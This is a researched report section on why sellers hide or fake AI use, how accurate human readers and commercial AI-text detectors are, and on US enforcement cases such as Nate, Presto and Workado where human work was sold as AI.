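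### Why sellers keep quiet

A seller who discloses AI use may lose trust even if the price doesn't fall. *Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows* (Ober, 2025) describes 13 experiments in which Schilke and Reimann tested how disclosure affects trust, with more than 5,000 participants. Students trusted a professor 16 per cent less after learning that the professor had used AI for grading. Clients trusted graphic designers 20 per cent less. In the test closest to product marketing, investors trusted firms 18 per cent less when the firms' advertisements disclosed AI use. Trust also fell when people said they had used AI only for proofreading, or that a human had reviewed its output.

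In a follow-up experiment on the reasons, Schilke and Reimann (2026), in *How Does AI Disclosure Shape Trust?*, asked 94 people to imagine working in a warehouse and showed them a dismissal letter from the managing director to a colleague. Those who saw that ChatGPT had drafted the letter gave the director an average trust score of 2.38, compared with 2.81 among those who saw no mention of AI (d = 0.46). They also considered the director's methods less typical and the director less committed and authentic. If AI bothers people partly because it is new, the loss of trust should shrink as its use becomes routine.

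Trust fell furthest when somebody else exposed the AI use. The University of Arizona's *Being honest about using AI at work makes people trust you less* (2025) suggests that being upfront may therefore be the better policy. That depends on the odds of exposure. On average, a seller who cares only about keeping trust does better to stay silent if

chance of exposure × trust lost when exposed < trust lost by disclosing

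Suppose a designer would lose 20 per cent of a client's trust by disclosing AI use, and all of it if exposed after staying silent. The designer loses less trust on average by staying silent if the chance of exposure is below one in five. If exposure would destroy only 40 per cent of the trust, silence is better at any chance below one in two. Most buyers can't identify AI work unaided, so for many sellers the real chance is probably well below either figure. Schilke and Reimann warn that the trust penalty for disclosure can encourage concealment and falls only on those who comply with a disclosure rule. In the University of Arizona article, they favour a workplace culture that treats AI use as normal, which they think could soften the penalty. They also say the threat of exposure can get people to comply with a mandatory disclosure policy if employers enforce it strictly.

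*Full Disclosure, Less Trust?* (2026), a study of news writing, describes a trade-off between readers' desire for transparency and their trust in AI-assisted articles, though not every disclosure lowered trust. The reason a publisher gives for using AI may also matter. *Unspectacular Feed* (2026), a paper on labels in social media feeds, cites an experiment on AI-generated news images in which people responded better when the publisher said it used AI to protect someone's privacy than when it said it did so to save money. Most sellers who replace people with AI do so to save money, so an honest explanation would often be less well received.

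The penalty can also be narrower than a general loss of trust. *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (2025) reports an experiment on a representative sample of British adults, in which an AI label made an article seem less accurate but had "limited broader effects".

### How labels affect unlabelled work

Leaving AI work unlabelled is most profitable when people assume a human made it, and they often do. Before their main experiments, Horton and colleagues asked 105 people to guess the origin of each image on a scale from 1 (definitely human) to 6 (definitely AI). The average guess was 2.60 for human images and 2.65 for AI ones. *Beauty Is Human* (2026) found that when people love a piece of AI-generated art, they think a human made it. The most appealing AI work would therefore benefit most from having no label.

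Suspicion reduces this advantage. In their second experiment, Horton and colleagues told one group that the images were a mixture of human and AI work, without saying which were which. This group rated the images as less skilful and marginally less expensive than did people who had heard nothing about AI. But their price ratings were still higher than those of people who thought all the images were AI-made. This resembles the discount in Akerlof's market for lemons.

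Labelling only some AI work can make the unlabelled AI work more believable. When platforms put credibility warnings on some posts, people become more inclined to believe the posts without one, even after the labelling policy is explained, according to *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* (2026). Researchers call this the implied truth effect. Those warnings were about accuracy, so the effect may not apply to labels about origin. An experiment cited in *Unspectacular Feed* did test origin labels, which marked AI-generated images. The labels made people less likely to believe false claims illustrated with those images, but more likely to believe false claims illustrated with human-made ones. They also made people more sceptical of true claims shown with a labelled image.

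Honest labelling may therefore make lying more profitable. If most AI illustrators label their work, buyers have better reason to assume that an unlabelled picture was made by a human, and the few who hide their use of AI benefit. Comparison with labelled AI work may add to this benefit. Horton and colleagues found that people judged a painting with a human label as more creative if they had just seen one with an AI label than if they had just seen another with a human label. Falsely claiming that a human made a picture should then be worth more in a shop that also sells openly labelled AI pictures.

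Disclosing AI use can hurt sellers when buyers compare their work with human work. In an experiment by Jakesch and colleagues, described in *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation*, people read identical human-written Airbnb profiles. Attributing a profile to AI lowered trust only if readers believed they were seeing a mix of human and AI profiles. This loss of trust might therefore fade in a market where everyone openly uses AI, but the first sellers to disclose would still face it.

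### Does an AI label ever raise the price?

On average, customers don't prefer products with an AI label, so AI washing makes little sense as a way to attract them. *Not all AI is created equal*, a meta-analysis of 440 effect sizes from more than 76,000 people, found that consumers responded less positively to AI by an average of 0.21 standard deviations. The effects were smaller in more realistic studies. Only 52 of the effect sizes came from studies with real incentives. They averaged −0.16, too close to the −0.22 in the other studies to show that incentives make a difference.

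The effect varies widely around this average. The analysis predicts that in a new setting it could lie anywhere from −1.20 to +0.78 standard deviations, so an AI label should help to sell some products. Another meta-analysis, of 163 studies, found that people prefer AI when they think it is more capable than humans and see no need for personal treatment. MIT's *How we really judge AI* calls this the Capability–Personalization Framework. By that logic, "AI-powered" should be a better selling point for an expense-checking tool than for a counselling service. This gives an expense-checking company some reason to hide that people do the work, and a counselling service a reason to present its chatbot as human.

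Evidence that AI claims raise a company's valuation comes mainly from funding data like the HEC Paris figures, which can't separate the effect of the label from that of the technology. To separate them, an experiment would need to show investors the same business plan with and without the AI claim. The investors in Schilke and Reimann's advertising test reacted badly to AI, but they were judging how a firm made its advertisements, not whether AI could cut its costs. Investors could, without contradiction, want AI in a firm's product and people in its marketing department. The firm could then gain both from falsely claiming that its product uses AI and from falsely denying that its marketing does.

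### From ratings to sales

Even a reliable drop in ratings is hard to convert into an estimate of lost sales. In *Artificial Aesthetics* (Karim, 2026), 117 participants rated texts from four AI models and bid for access to the models. They had consistent preferences in style, but their ratings of a text's aesthetic quality had no statistically significant relationship with their bids. Abel and Johnson did find that higher ratings went with higher bids. Ratings may predict spending on a story better than spending on access to a chatbot, and 117 people is a small sample for concluding that no relationship exists.

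Experiments also leave out the stage at which many buyers decide whether to look at a work at all. Abel and Johnson asked readers for bids halfway through the story, when they already wanted to know how it ended. In a bookshop, a customer who sees "written by AI" on the cover may never open the book. The bids were also private, whereas people buy some art to display or give away, and may pay more for human work that others will see. Both differences would make the premium larger in real markets than in the experiment.

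Other differences would make the label's effect smaller in real shops. Experimenters display the label prominently, while a shop may bury it in the product details. They also hold the work constant, which isolates the label's effect but removes any difference in quality or price. A reader who would pay slightly more for a human novel of equal quality may still choose an AI novel that costs a fifth as much. Some online retailers had begun to require labels on AI-generated books by January 2025, but Abel and Johnson noted that nobody had yet studied how those labels affected sales.

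Averages are also a poor guide to specialist markets. A portrait painter who needs 30 customers a year could make a living even if 99 per cent of the public refused to pay a premium for human work, and so could someone who used AI to impersonate that painter. An online sample of several hundred people might include only a few buyers willing to pay the premium, and their bids would barely change the average.

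Sellers may also lie because they expect a premium that buyers won't pay. In the game market, amateur designers predicted that their own games would fetch 9 cents more than the AI's, and professionals predicted 17 cents more, but buyers preferred the AI's games. Those predictions were about quality rather than labels, but they show that sellers can badly misjudge buyers. A seller who has read that nearly three quarters of people say they would pay extra for human work has a motive to claim that a product is human-made, even if few of them actually would.

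## Tests of whether people and software can tell AI work from human work

Lying about whether a human or an AI made something is risky only if somebody can find out, and the easiest way to find out would be to examine the work itself. Most people do little better than chance when they try to tell the two apart. A few experienced readers do very well, and so does the best detection software, at least until somebody edits the text to evade it.

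### Readers and listeners

Jakesch and colleagues tested whether people could tell short self-introductions written by AI from those written by humans. Across six experiments with 4,600 participants, people judged the origin correctly 50 to 52 per cent of the time, according to *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026). *Human heuristics for AI-generated language are flawed* (2022), the paper by Jakesch and colleagues, reports that participants took family words and first-person pronouns as signs of a human writer, although the AI texts contained just as many.

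People did slightly worse than chance at telling AI poems from human ones. Porter and Machery showed non-expert readers five poems by famous poets and five that ChatGPT 3.5 had generated in those poets' styles. Of 16,340 judgements, 46.6 per cent were correct, according to *AI-generated poetry is indistinguishable from human-written poetry and is rated more favorably*. The five poems that readers least often judged to be human were all by real poets, Nature Asia reports. Porter and Machery suggest that readers found the AI poems easier to understand, liked them more, and assumed that the poems they liked must be human. Davis (2024), in *ChatGPT’s Poetry is Incompetent and Banal*, has a low opinion of the AI poems, but that doesn't contradict the result, because people who seldom read poetry may well prefer a bad poem they can easily understand to a good one they find difficult.

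These experiments used models that are now several years old, but newer studies give no sign that the task has become easier. *Can Humans Tell?* (2026) collected 2,318 judgements of news texts from 1,054 people, who gave human and AI texts almost the same scores. Accuracy improved over the first 15 to 20 texts and fell after about 30, as participants increasingly answered "fake". But the average participant judged only about two texts, so this pattern must come from the few who judged many more. Teaching experience doesn't help much. *Is it Cake or is it AI?* (2026), a systematic review, includes a test in which 63 university lecturers recognised 57 per cent of AI texts and 64 per cent of human ones.

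The best-known figure for music comes from an October 2025 survey in which the polling firm Ipsos played three clips to 9,000 people in eight countries. Deezer (2025), the streaming service that paid for the survey, announced that 97 per cent could not tell AI music from human music. All three clips were rock, two of them AI-generated and one from a 1970 album by the British band Juicy Lucy, according to TechCentral.ie's *Research finds many listeners can’t tell difference between real and AI-generated music* (2025). The 97 per cent is a share of people, not an error rate per clip. If it counts everyone who got at least one clip wrong, random guessing would have produced 87.5 per cent. By that measure, listeners did worse than chance, unless "don't know" counted as a failure. One misleading clip could explain a worse-than-chance result. Three clips are too few to show how people would do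 with other music.

The main exception is people who write with AI a lot. Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025), in *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks*, paid readers to judge non-fiction articles, half of them AI-generated. Four readers who rarely used language models, or never used them for writing, caught 57 per cent of the AI articles and wrongly labelled about 52 per cent of the human ones as AI, but rated their confidence at 4 out of 5. Five readers who often wrote with language models caught 93 per cent of the AI articles and wrongly labelled 3 or 4 per cent of the human ones. The majority vote of these five was wrong on only one of 300 articles, even though some of the AI articles had been paraphrased or humanised.

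The vote was much more reliable than the individual readers. One of the five detected none of the 30 humanised articles, and another wrongly labelled 30 per cent of the human articles in one batch as AI-written. Russell and colleagues noticed the first reader they found because of a near-perfect score, then recruited four others with similar habits, so the experiment shows that such people exist, but not that every heavy user of ChatGPT is one. At $2 per reader, a vote costs $10 an article. A publisher could afford that for a disputed novel extract, but a marketplace could not afford it for every product review.

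Isley, Gaebler and Goel (2026), in *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized*, asked five admissions officers at a US master's programme to rate up to 100 essays for signs of AI. Given one AI essay and one human essay, their ratings would rank the AI essay as more suspicious about 70 per cent of the time. The detector GPTZero supplied the labels, so this figure measures how well the officers agreed with the software. Of the essays the officers suspected, GPTZero had classified about a third as human. The officers also gave suspected essays lower marks for quality, so a mistaken suspicion can hurt honest applicants even when nobody accuses them of using AI.

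### How AI detectors work

A detector gives each text a score and flags the text if the score reaches a threshold. The false positive rate is the share of human texts that it flags, and the false negative rate, or miss rate, is the share of AI texts that it doesn't flag. Raising the threshold lowers the false positive rate but usually raises the miss rate.

*Style as a Confound* (Park, Jeong and Kim, 2026) sorts detectors into three families. The oldest use a language model to measure how predictable the words are, since AI text tends to be more predictable than human text. Zero-shot detectors use more elaborate comparisons, such as how probable the same words are under two different models, but still need no training on examples. Classifiers learn the difference from large collections of labelled human and AI texts. According to the research organisation Epoch AI, among commercial products,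 GPTZero measures how surprising the word choices are and how much that surprise varies, while Pangram and Originality.ai are classifiers.

Unlike watermarking, these methods don't need the AI company's cooperation. But they all infer origin from style, so they can be wrong when a person's writing resembles typical AI text or an AI system's writing doesn't.

### Error rates of current detectors

In *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*, Jabarian and Imas (2025) tested detectors on 1,992 human passages from before 2020, including news, novels, résumés and product reviews, and on matching passages from four AI models. Their main tables use whichever threshold worked best on the same passages, which makes every detector look better than it would in practice. The table below gives their results at a fixed threshold of 0.5, with the range across the four models. The 2026 columns give Epoch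 AI's results for the detector versions on sale in June 2026, tested on 495 passages by 99 authors and 297 AI passages of each kind.

| Detector | Human text flagged, 2025 | AI text missed, 2025 | Human text flagged, 2026 | Plain AI text missed, 2026 | AI text imitating an author missed, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pangram | 0% | 1.3–2.7% | 0% | 0% | 10% |
| GPTZero | 0.7% | 0.3–2.9% | 0% | 0.7% | 11% |
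| Originality.ai | 0.1% | 2.7–37% | 4% | 0.3% | 18% |

These are very good results for text that nobody has tried to disguise, but not every detector did so well. An older open-source classifier in the 2025 test flagged 95 per cent of the human passages. Even a detector that made no errors in 495 passages could still wrongly flag up to about 0.6 per cent of human text. Originality.ai's 19 errors were mostly in fiction, where it flagged 10 per cent of the human passages, a worrying rate for anyone checking novels. When AI imitated an author, scientific writing was the hardest genre to detect, and each detector missed about a quarter of those passages or slightly more.

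A stricter threshold doesn't always reduce false positives. GPTZero's false positive rate in the 2025 test was the same at every threshold from 0.1 to 0.9, because the human passages it mistook for AI work had very high scores. The rate fell below 0.5 per cent only when GPTZero flagged nothing. Pangram could meet the same limit while missing at most 0.35 per cent of any model's texts.

Isley and colleagues ran detectors on real application essays from the three admissions cycles before ChatGPT, when any flag was almost certainly a mistake. GPTZero's strictest verdict, "AI" with high confidence, wrongly flagged 0.1 to 0.3 per cent of essays. Because each applicant submitted several essays, 0.5 to 1.4 per cent of applicants had at least one flagged. Pangram flagged at least one essay from 0.2 to 0.5 per cent of applicants, or from 6 to 12 per cent if "mixed" verdicts also counted as AI. How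 an institution treats "mixed" verdicts can therefore matter more than which detector it buys.

Good detectors also disagree with one another. In *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* (2025), GPTZero and Pangram classified 118 of 1,000 articles differently. Pangram labeled 108 of those articles as AI and GPTZero labeled them as human.

Some disagreement is inevitable when AI has only edited a text. For *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (2026), Karr, Khvatskii and colleagues had an AI model polish the abstracts of published papers. Pangram flagged 64 per cent of the polished abstracts from 2013–2015 and 80 per cent of those from 2023–2025, while GPTZero flagged 38 and 49 per cent. Neither detector flagged any of the unpolished abstracts from the earlier period. The paper treats the flags on polished text as a danger to honest authors, which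 is fair if the rules allow AI editing. But the model was instructed to improve the prose, not just correct the grammar. If the rules require every word to be the author's own, most of those flags would be correct.

### Short texts and non-native writers

A short text gives a detector less evidence, and many of the texts that matter in online markets are short. Jabarian and Imas examined passages of under 50 words separately. On product reviews of that length, GPTZero missed between 1 and 13 per cent of the AI texts, depending on the model that generated them, and wrongly flagged 3 per cent of the human ones. Pangram missed at most 1.5 per cent and wrongly flagged 1.9 per cent. The highest miss rates were for short news items, at 44 per cent for GPTZero and 22 per cent for Pangram. However, the published rates for those items are all multiples of one ninth, which suggests only nine items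 per model, so Pangram's 22 per cent was probably two misses.

Concern that detectors misjudge non-native writers goes back to a 2023 test by Liang and colleagues, described in *Computational Approaches to Understanding Large Language Model Impact on Writing* (2025). Seven detectors wrongly flagged an average of 61 per cent of 91 essays written for TOEFL, an English test for non-native speakers, as AI-written, but made almost no mistakes on essays by American 13- and 14-year-olds. This is probably because people writing in a second language use a narrower range of words, which makes their text more predictable.

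The best current detectors seem to have largely overcome the bias against non-native speakers, though people still quote the 61 per cent figure as if it applied to all detectors. *Detecting AI-Generated Essays in Writing Assessment* (2026) concludes that carefully developed detectors need not have this bias. Isley and colleagues found no sign that GPTZero wrongly flagged international applicants to a competitive master's programme more often than domestic ones. Those applicants probably write better English than most people who take TOEFL, so a weaker bias could remain against less fluent writers.

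Park and colleagues, one of whom works for an editing company, ran 13 free, publicly available detectors on academic manuscripts that non-native English speakers wrote between 2018 and 2022. The detectors' false positive rates ranged from 0 to 100 per cent on the same manuscripts. After human editors improved the English, AI scores rose on some detectors and fell on others. A student's essay could therefore get almost any result, depending on which free detector the teacher uses.

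### Loss of accuracy after humanising

Jabarian and Imas also put every AI passage through a commercial humanising tool. GPTZero then missed between 26 and 77 per cent of them, depending on the genre and the AI model. Originality.ai missed between 2 and 21 per cent, and Pangram missed at most 5 per cent.

Karr and colleagues did not find the same result for Pangram a year later. Pangram missed 13.5 per cent of the AI-rewritten versions of recent abstracts before they were humanised and 96.6 per cent afterwards. GPTZero's miss rate rose from 38.4 to 96.1 per cent. The two studies used different humanising tools, kinds of text and versions of Pangram, any of which could explain why their results for Pangram differed.

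Detectors' scores for humanised text can depend heavily on which humanising tool was used. In *Humanized but Still True?*, Wang, Zhu and Chen (2026) analysed text from 11 commercial humanising tools. Seven commercial detectors had scored the text from 0 (AI) to 1 (human). The average score was 0.13 for the least effective tool and 0.96 for the most effective. A detector company can therefore truthfully advertise that its product catches text from one humanising tool even if it misses nearly all the text from another. Detectors and humanising tools also change every few months, so any miss rate for humanised text goes out of date fairly quickly.

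Humanising tools leave other traces. Wang and colleagues found that each tool changed or dropped at least one number, name or quoted phrase in 35 to 65 per cent of the documents that contained any. Most of the changes were to quoted phrases, and many were harmless. A university can still check whether an essay's quotations are accurate, even if it can't prove who wrote the essay.

### Why the same detector can be right 97 per cent or 48 per cent of the time

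Suppose a detector catches 90 per cent of AI texts and wrongly flags 1 per cent of human ones. A university runs it on 1,000 essays, of which AI wrote 300. The detector flags 270 of the AI essays and 7 of the 700 human ones, so 97 per cent of its 277 flags are right.

Now suppose AI wrote only 10 of the 1,000. The detector flags 9 of them and about 10 of the 990 human essays. Of these 19 flags, fewer than half are right, although the detector is exactly as accurate as before. In general,

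share of flags that are right = (*a* × *d*) ÷ (*a* × *d* + (1 − *a*) × *f*)

where *a* is the share of texts written by AI, *d* is the share of AI texts that the detector catches and *f* is its false positive rate. When AI texts are rare, the false positive rate matters most. If it were 0.1 per cent instead of 1 per cent, about 90 per cent of the flags in the second case would be right.

In the first case, 723 essays pass the detector, and AI wrote 30 of them, or about 4 per cent. If humanising cut the detector's catch rate from 90 to 10 per cent, 963 essays would pass, and AI would have written 270 of them, or 28 per cent. The university would then learn almost nothing from a pass, since AI wrote 30 per cent of all the essays.

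Small false positive rates also add up over many essays. Do's *AI detectors and the fairness gap* describes how Vanderbilt University switched off Turnitin's AI detector after considering the 1 per cent false positive rate that the company had reported. Vanderbilt had put about 75,000 papers through Turnitin in a year, so it estimated that the detector could have wrongly flagged some 750. At the same rate, a student who honestly writes 40 essays during a degree would have a 33 per cent chance of at least one false flag if the errors were independent. They probably aren't, because people keep their style, so the false flags would fall repeatedly on a few students.

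### The Workado case

Anyone who relies on a detector also has to trust the seller's accuracy figures. Workado, formerly Content at Scale AI, advertised its detector as 98 per cent accurate across all types of text from programs such as ChatGPT and Claude, according to the Federal Register (2025), the US government's official journal. It also said it had developed the product using a wide range of material, including blog posts and Wikipedia entries.

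The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) alleged in April 2025 that the model behind Workado's product had been trained or fine-tuned only to classify academic writing. Independent testing found the product 53 per cent accurate on general-purpose text, according to the FTC's complaint. Random guessing would average 50 per cent if half the texts in such a test were human. The agency charged Workado under section 5(a) of the FTC Act, which prohibits deceptive business practices.

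Workado settled, so no court ruled on the allegations. The FTC received two public comments on the proposed order. It gave final approval on 28 August 2025, according to the law firm Frankfurt Kurnit. The order bars Workado from advertising the accuracy of its detection products unless it has "competent and reliable evidence" for the claim. It doesn't set a minimum accuracy, so Workado could still sell a detector that is right 53 per cent of the time as long as it didn't claim higher accuracy.

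Workado made a claim about what its detector could do, and customers could have tested it themselves. On 20 texts of known origin, a detector that is 98 per cent accurate should make about one mistake at most, while a 53 per cent accurate detector should make about nine. But a customer who tested Workado's detector only on academic papers, the kind of text it was allegedly trained for, might not have noticed a problem.

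### Investigating, punishing and certifying

How much harm a detector's errors do depends on how people use its results. A fair number of false positives is tolerable when the results are used only to decide what to investigate. If a flag leads only to a request for drafts and a conversation about the essay, the 7 honest students in the first example lose an hour each, and the university finds most of the 270 others. Misses are tolerable too, because a teacher may notice something that the software didn't. Do argues that a score can justify "a closer look, never a verdict", and Karr and colleagues also say that scores aren't sufficient evidence of misconduct.

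A detector used to decide whom to punish can miss some AI work, but it must wrongly flag very few people. Even if 97 per cent of its flags are right, about 3 in every 100 people punished because of them will be innocent. Checking with a second detector helps less than it seems to, because detectors often make the same mistakes. In Liang and colleagues' test, all seven detectors wrongly flagged the same 18 of 91 TOEFL essays as AI-written. If their errors had been independent, all seven should have flagged the same essay in about 3 cases at most.

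For certification, wrongly rejecting human text is a more tolerable error than passing AI text. Every AI text that passes gets a false "human-made" label, while an honest author who is wrongly rejected can appeal with drafts and notes. Pangram's *Technical Report on the Pangram AI-Generated Text Classifier* (2024) makes this point against a competitor, arguing that a high miss rate undermines a detector's ability to confirm that human text is human. Certificates also attract the sellers most willing to humanise their text, and those who can buy access to the same detector can test it before applying. A certifier can reasonably use a detector to decide which applications to examine more closely, but a pass alone is poor evidence that a person wrote the text.

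## Court and regulator records of human work sold as AI

Most of the detailed evidence about human work sold as AI comes from US cases in which the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) or federal prosecutors obtained company records. With a subpoena, investigators can read a company's payroll, server logs and managers' messages to one another, which are much better evidence of who did the work than the finished text, the only evidence an AI detector has. How much a case proves depends on how far it has got. An indictment or a complaint contains only allegations. In a settlement, the company usually accepts an order without admitting or denying the agency's findings. A court establishes the facts only after a guilty plea or a trial.

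### Nate

Nate's investors wanted to know its automation rate, the share of orders that the shopping app completed without a person. According to the SEC's *Complaint* (2025), an employee of a venture capital fund asked Saniger in February 2020 how often "a human needs to get involved". Saniger put the success rate at 93 to 97 per cent if Nate's users represented the whole world, and above 99 per cent for its target customers and the sites they used most. The SEC alleges that workers were then completing virtually every order by hand.

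That fund and another each invested $4 million within about five weeks. Nate raised roughly $34 million more in a second round, which closed in June 2021, and Saniger sold $3 million of his own shares to one of the investors. That month, a Nate employee confirmed to Saniger in a message that the automation rate was "essentially zero".

An employee of the first fund tried the app and successfully bought something. But Saniger allegedly kept engineers on standby during demonstrations, and gave them a "VIP" list of investors' email addresses so that workers could complete those people's later orders promptly. The fund therefore could not tell from a successful purchase whether software or a person had made it. Saniger allegedly told the other fund that an order took ten seconds on average, and the SEC says that a person would have needed much longer. An investor who timed 20 orders placed from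 an email address the company didn't recognize might have noticed the delay.

Most of Nate's staff could not have warned investors either, because they could not see the automation rate. According to the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York, Saniger restricted access to the dashboard that displayed it and told employees to keep the rate secret, calling the figures a "trade secret". Meanwhile, hundreds of contractors in the Philippine call centre placed the orders.

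In the autumn of 2021, Nate began to use bots, simple programs that follow a fixed routine on a website, and they soon completed a significant portion of orders. But Saniger had repeatedly told investors that Nate did not use "dumb bots", and Nate's first pitch document had explained that it avoided them because they crash whenever a shop adds a product or changes its design. If the allegations are correct, the bots made it partly true that machines placed the orders, but the claim about what Nate's technology could do remained false.

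In June 2022 the news site The Information published doubts about Nate's AI. Saniger still maintained that people only trained the AI and handled payment risks and certain "edge cases", according to *The First Real Test*, a survey of AI cases by the law firm Quinn Emanuel. Nate failed to raise another round and closed in January 2023, and its investors got nothing back.

Saniger pleaded not guilty in December 2025 to one count of securities fraud and one of wire fraud, each of which carries a maximum sentence of 20 years. MLex's *Former Nate CEO pleads not guilty to US fraud charges* (2025) reports that the court set a $250,000 bond that allows him to live in Spain. The SEC's civil case moved more slowly because the agency had to serve the papers in Spain. The civil case was due for a first conference in June 2026, and the criminal case was due for a status conference on 5 November. Neither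 case had produced a reported verdict or settlement by early December, so the government's account of Nate is still unproven.

A trial could depend on wording. The answer of 93 to 97 per cent came with so many conditions that a jury might read it as a projection. The pitch document is harder to read that way because it described full automation as something Nate already had. The restricted dashboard would also be awkward for the defence, because a founder who believed the automation rate had little reason to hide it from staff.

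### Presto Automation

The evidence against Presto Automation is stronger, though no court tested it. Presto, a California company, sold restaurants Presto Voice, a system that took drive-through orders. The SEC's *In the Matter of Presto Automation Inc* (2025) is a settlement order covering statements Presto made between November 2021 and May 2023, a period in which it went public through a merger. Presto accepted the order without admitting or denying the findings.

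Until September 2022, every unit Presto had installed commercially ran on speech recognition that another company, Hi Auto, owned and operated. Filings for the merger nevertheless described it as "our technology". A press release in January 2022 mentioned Hi Auto once, as a partner in developing the product, but the SEC did not consider that adequate disclosure. This part of the case concerns whose AI Presto used, not whether people did the work.

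Presto began installing its own system in September 2022, and it relied on workers to enter every order. Software turned the customer's speech into text. A worker, often in the Philippines or India, read the text and entered the order, and the software read a confirmation back to the customer. A more advanced version, which Presto began testing in June 2023, still needed a person for about 70 per cent of orders, and most restaurants with Presto's own technology kept the original version until at least December. In five filings between October 2022 and May 2023, Presto claimed that the product eliminated human order taking.

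Presto also told investors that its "non-intervention" rate was above 95 per cent. The figure counted only interventions by the restaurant's own staff, so an order that a worker in the Philippines had typed in could still count as having no intervention. This definition might satisfy a restaurant owner, who saves the same wages whoever takes the order, but for investors it left out the main cost, which was Presto's payments to the overseas workers. Presto had overstated its performance even by this measure. In December 2023 it disclosed that the average across restaurants using its own technology was 85 per cent.

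Several Presto executives questioned the company's claims about automation. In October 2022 one warned colleagues not to quote an "automation rate" to customers, because the phrase implied that nobody was supervising. In January 2023 another objected that Presto was advertising 95 per cent accuracy to investors while "AI is doing NONE of the work". This slightly overstated the problem, because the software did transcribe the speech. Presto corrected its statements only after it learned that the SEC was investigating.

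The settlement ordered Presto not to break the same rules again. It imposed no civil penalty, as The D&O Diary points out, although Presto had received about $59 million from two share offerings during the period. The SEC took into account Presto's cooperation and its poor financial condition. Nasdaq had suspended trading in its shares in August 2024. An order like this does little to deter other companies, but a fine on a nearly insolvent business would have fallen largely on its creditors and the shareholders it had misled.

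Restaurant Dive reported that Presto later announced a test of a version without the overseas workers, in which the software takes the order and hands over to restaurant staff if it gets stuck. If that version worked as described, it was close to what Presto had already told investors it had.

### What the government has to prove

The SEC used different laws against Saniger and Presto. In the Nate case it relies on two anti-fraud provisions, section 10(b) of the Securities Exchange Act and section 17(a) of the Securities Act. Under section 10(b) and its implementing rule, Rule 10b-5, the SEC must show that someone knowingly or recklessly made a false or misleading statement of material fact in connection with the purchase or sale of securities. A fact is material if a reasonable investor would have considered it important. The rule also covers other schemes to defraud, such as staged demonstrations.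 Criminal prosecutors must prove deliberate wrongdoing beyond reasonable doubt.

The SEC used only one part of section 17(a) against Presto, the part that applies to anyone who obtains money through untrue or misleading statements when selling securities. Negligence is enough to violate it, so the SEC didn't have to prove that Presto's executives meant to deceive anybody, although their messages suggest that some of them knew investors would be misled. To show that the facts were material, the SEC cited a stock analyst who followed Presto closely but hadn't known how many orders humans were taking until Presto disclosed it in November 2023.

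The FTC protects buyers rather than investors. Under section 5 of the FTC Act, a claim is deceptive if it is likely to mislead customers acting reasonably about something that would affect their decision. The seller's intentions don't matter. A seller also needs a reasonable basis for any factual claim before making it, so the FTC can win by showing that the seller had no adequate evidence that the product worked, without proving that it fails.

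That duty especially suits origin claims, because a customer can't disprove a claim that software handles every order, while the seller can check its logs. Fleischaker (2026), in *"Operation AI Comply" 2 Years Later*, a post for the law firm Holland & Knight, advises companies to record their testing and performance data when they make a claim. The same standards apply whether the customer is a consumer or another business.

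All these tests are easier to apply to numbers than to slogans. Investigators could compare Nate's claim of 93 per cent and Presto's claim of 95 per cent with internal figures, whereas "AI-powered" can be true of almost any software. Quinn Emanuel tells its clients to take particular care with "concrete, verifiable metrics". That is sound advice for an honest company, but a dishonest one can follow it by removing the number and still giving the same impression, as Drugov and Troya-Martinez's model of vague lies would predict.

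### Cases with no hidden workers

Most US cases about false AI claims did not involve people secretly doing the AI's work. The SEC's first two, in March 2024, were against the investment advisers Delphia and Global Predictions for overstating their technology. According to Quinn Emanuel, Delphia claimed to use machine learning to "predict which companies and trends are about to make it big", while Global Predictions called itself the "first regulated AI financial advisor". The SEC found both claims false or misleading. Delphia paid a penalty of $225,000 and Global Predictions paid $175,000, without admitting or denying the findings.

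The advertising company Kubient sold software called KAI, which was supposed to detect fake views of online advertisements. It told investors that KAI had prevented about 300 per cent more fraud than rival products. The SEC alleged that Kubient had analysed "no actual data". Its former chief executive pleaded guilty in a parallel criminal case and was sentenced to a year and a day in prison for an accounting fraud scheme.

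Quinn Emanuel describes Saniger's case as the first about AI disclosures to head for trial. Juries have since reached verdicts in two similar cases. *Las Vegas Entrepreneur Found Guilty In Multimillion Dollar Crypto Investment Fraud* (Faridi, 2026) reports that a federal jury in Nevada convicted Brent Kovar in August 2026 of taking about $24 million from at least 400 people. Kovar had marketed Profit Connect as an investment business that used AI software, but prosecutors described it as a Ponzi scheme, which pays earlier investors with later investors' money. Law360's *Founder Of Crypto Startup Block Bits Convicted Of Fraud* reports that a California jury convicted Japheth Dillman of deceiving investors in the cryptocurrency company Block Bits by claiming that its automated trading platform was running. These verdicts show that juries will convict people who lie about automated systems,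 but they give little guidance for Nate, where customers received what they had ordered.

Lawyers disagree about how many AI-washing cases the FTC has brought. DLA Piper's *FTC AI-washing action underscores enforcement in business-to-business context* (2026) counts thirteen from 2024 to May 2026. Fleischaker writes that the agency started more than a dozen in 2025 alone. Both counts can't be right under the same definition, because the FTC also announced a group of AI cases in September 2024 and another case in May 2026. DLA Piper's figure is more plausible, since it covers a stated period, and Fleischaker may have mistaken a running total for a single year's. The total also depends on how complaints are grouped, and DLA Piper counts three complaints about one advertising service as a single case.

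DLA Piper does not name all thirteen, but twelve cases from that period can be sorted by what the FTC alleged:

| Main allegation | Cases | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Customers would not earn what the seller promised | Ascend Ecom, Ecommerce Empire Builders, FBA Machine, Click Profit, Growth Cave | 5 |
| The product could not do what the seller said, or the seller lacked evidence that it could | DoNotPay, Evolv, IntelliVision, accessiBe, Workado | 5 |
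| Both of these | Air AI | 1 |
| The AI tool did not exist | Cox Media Group and two partners | 1 |

None of the twelve cases rested mainly on an allegation that people were secretly doing work that customers believed an AI did. The earnings cases resemble older frauds in which a seller promises easy income from an online shop. In these cases, the seller gives AI as the reason the customer will barely have to work. Growth Cave, for example, sold a business opportunity with software that would supposedly do much of the work for the customer. In the Air AI case, the FTC objected to promises of earnings and refunds as well as to the claim that the product could replace staff. It said some customers had lost as much as $250,000.

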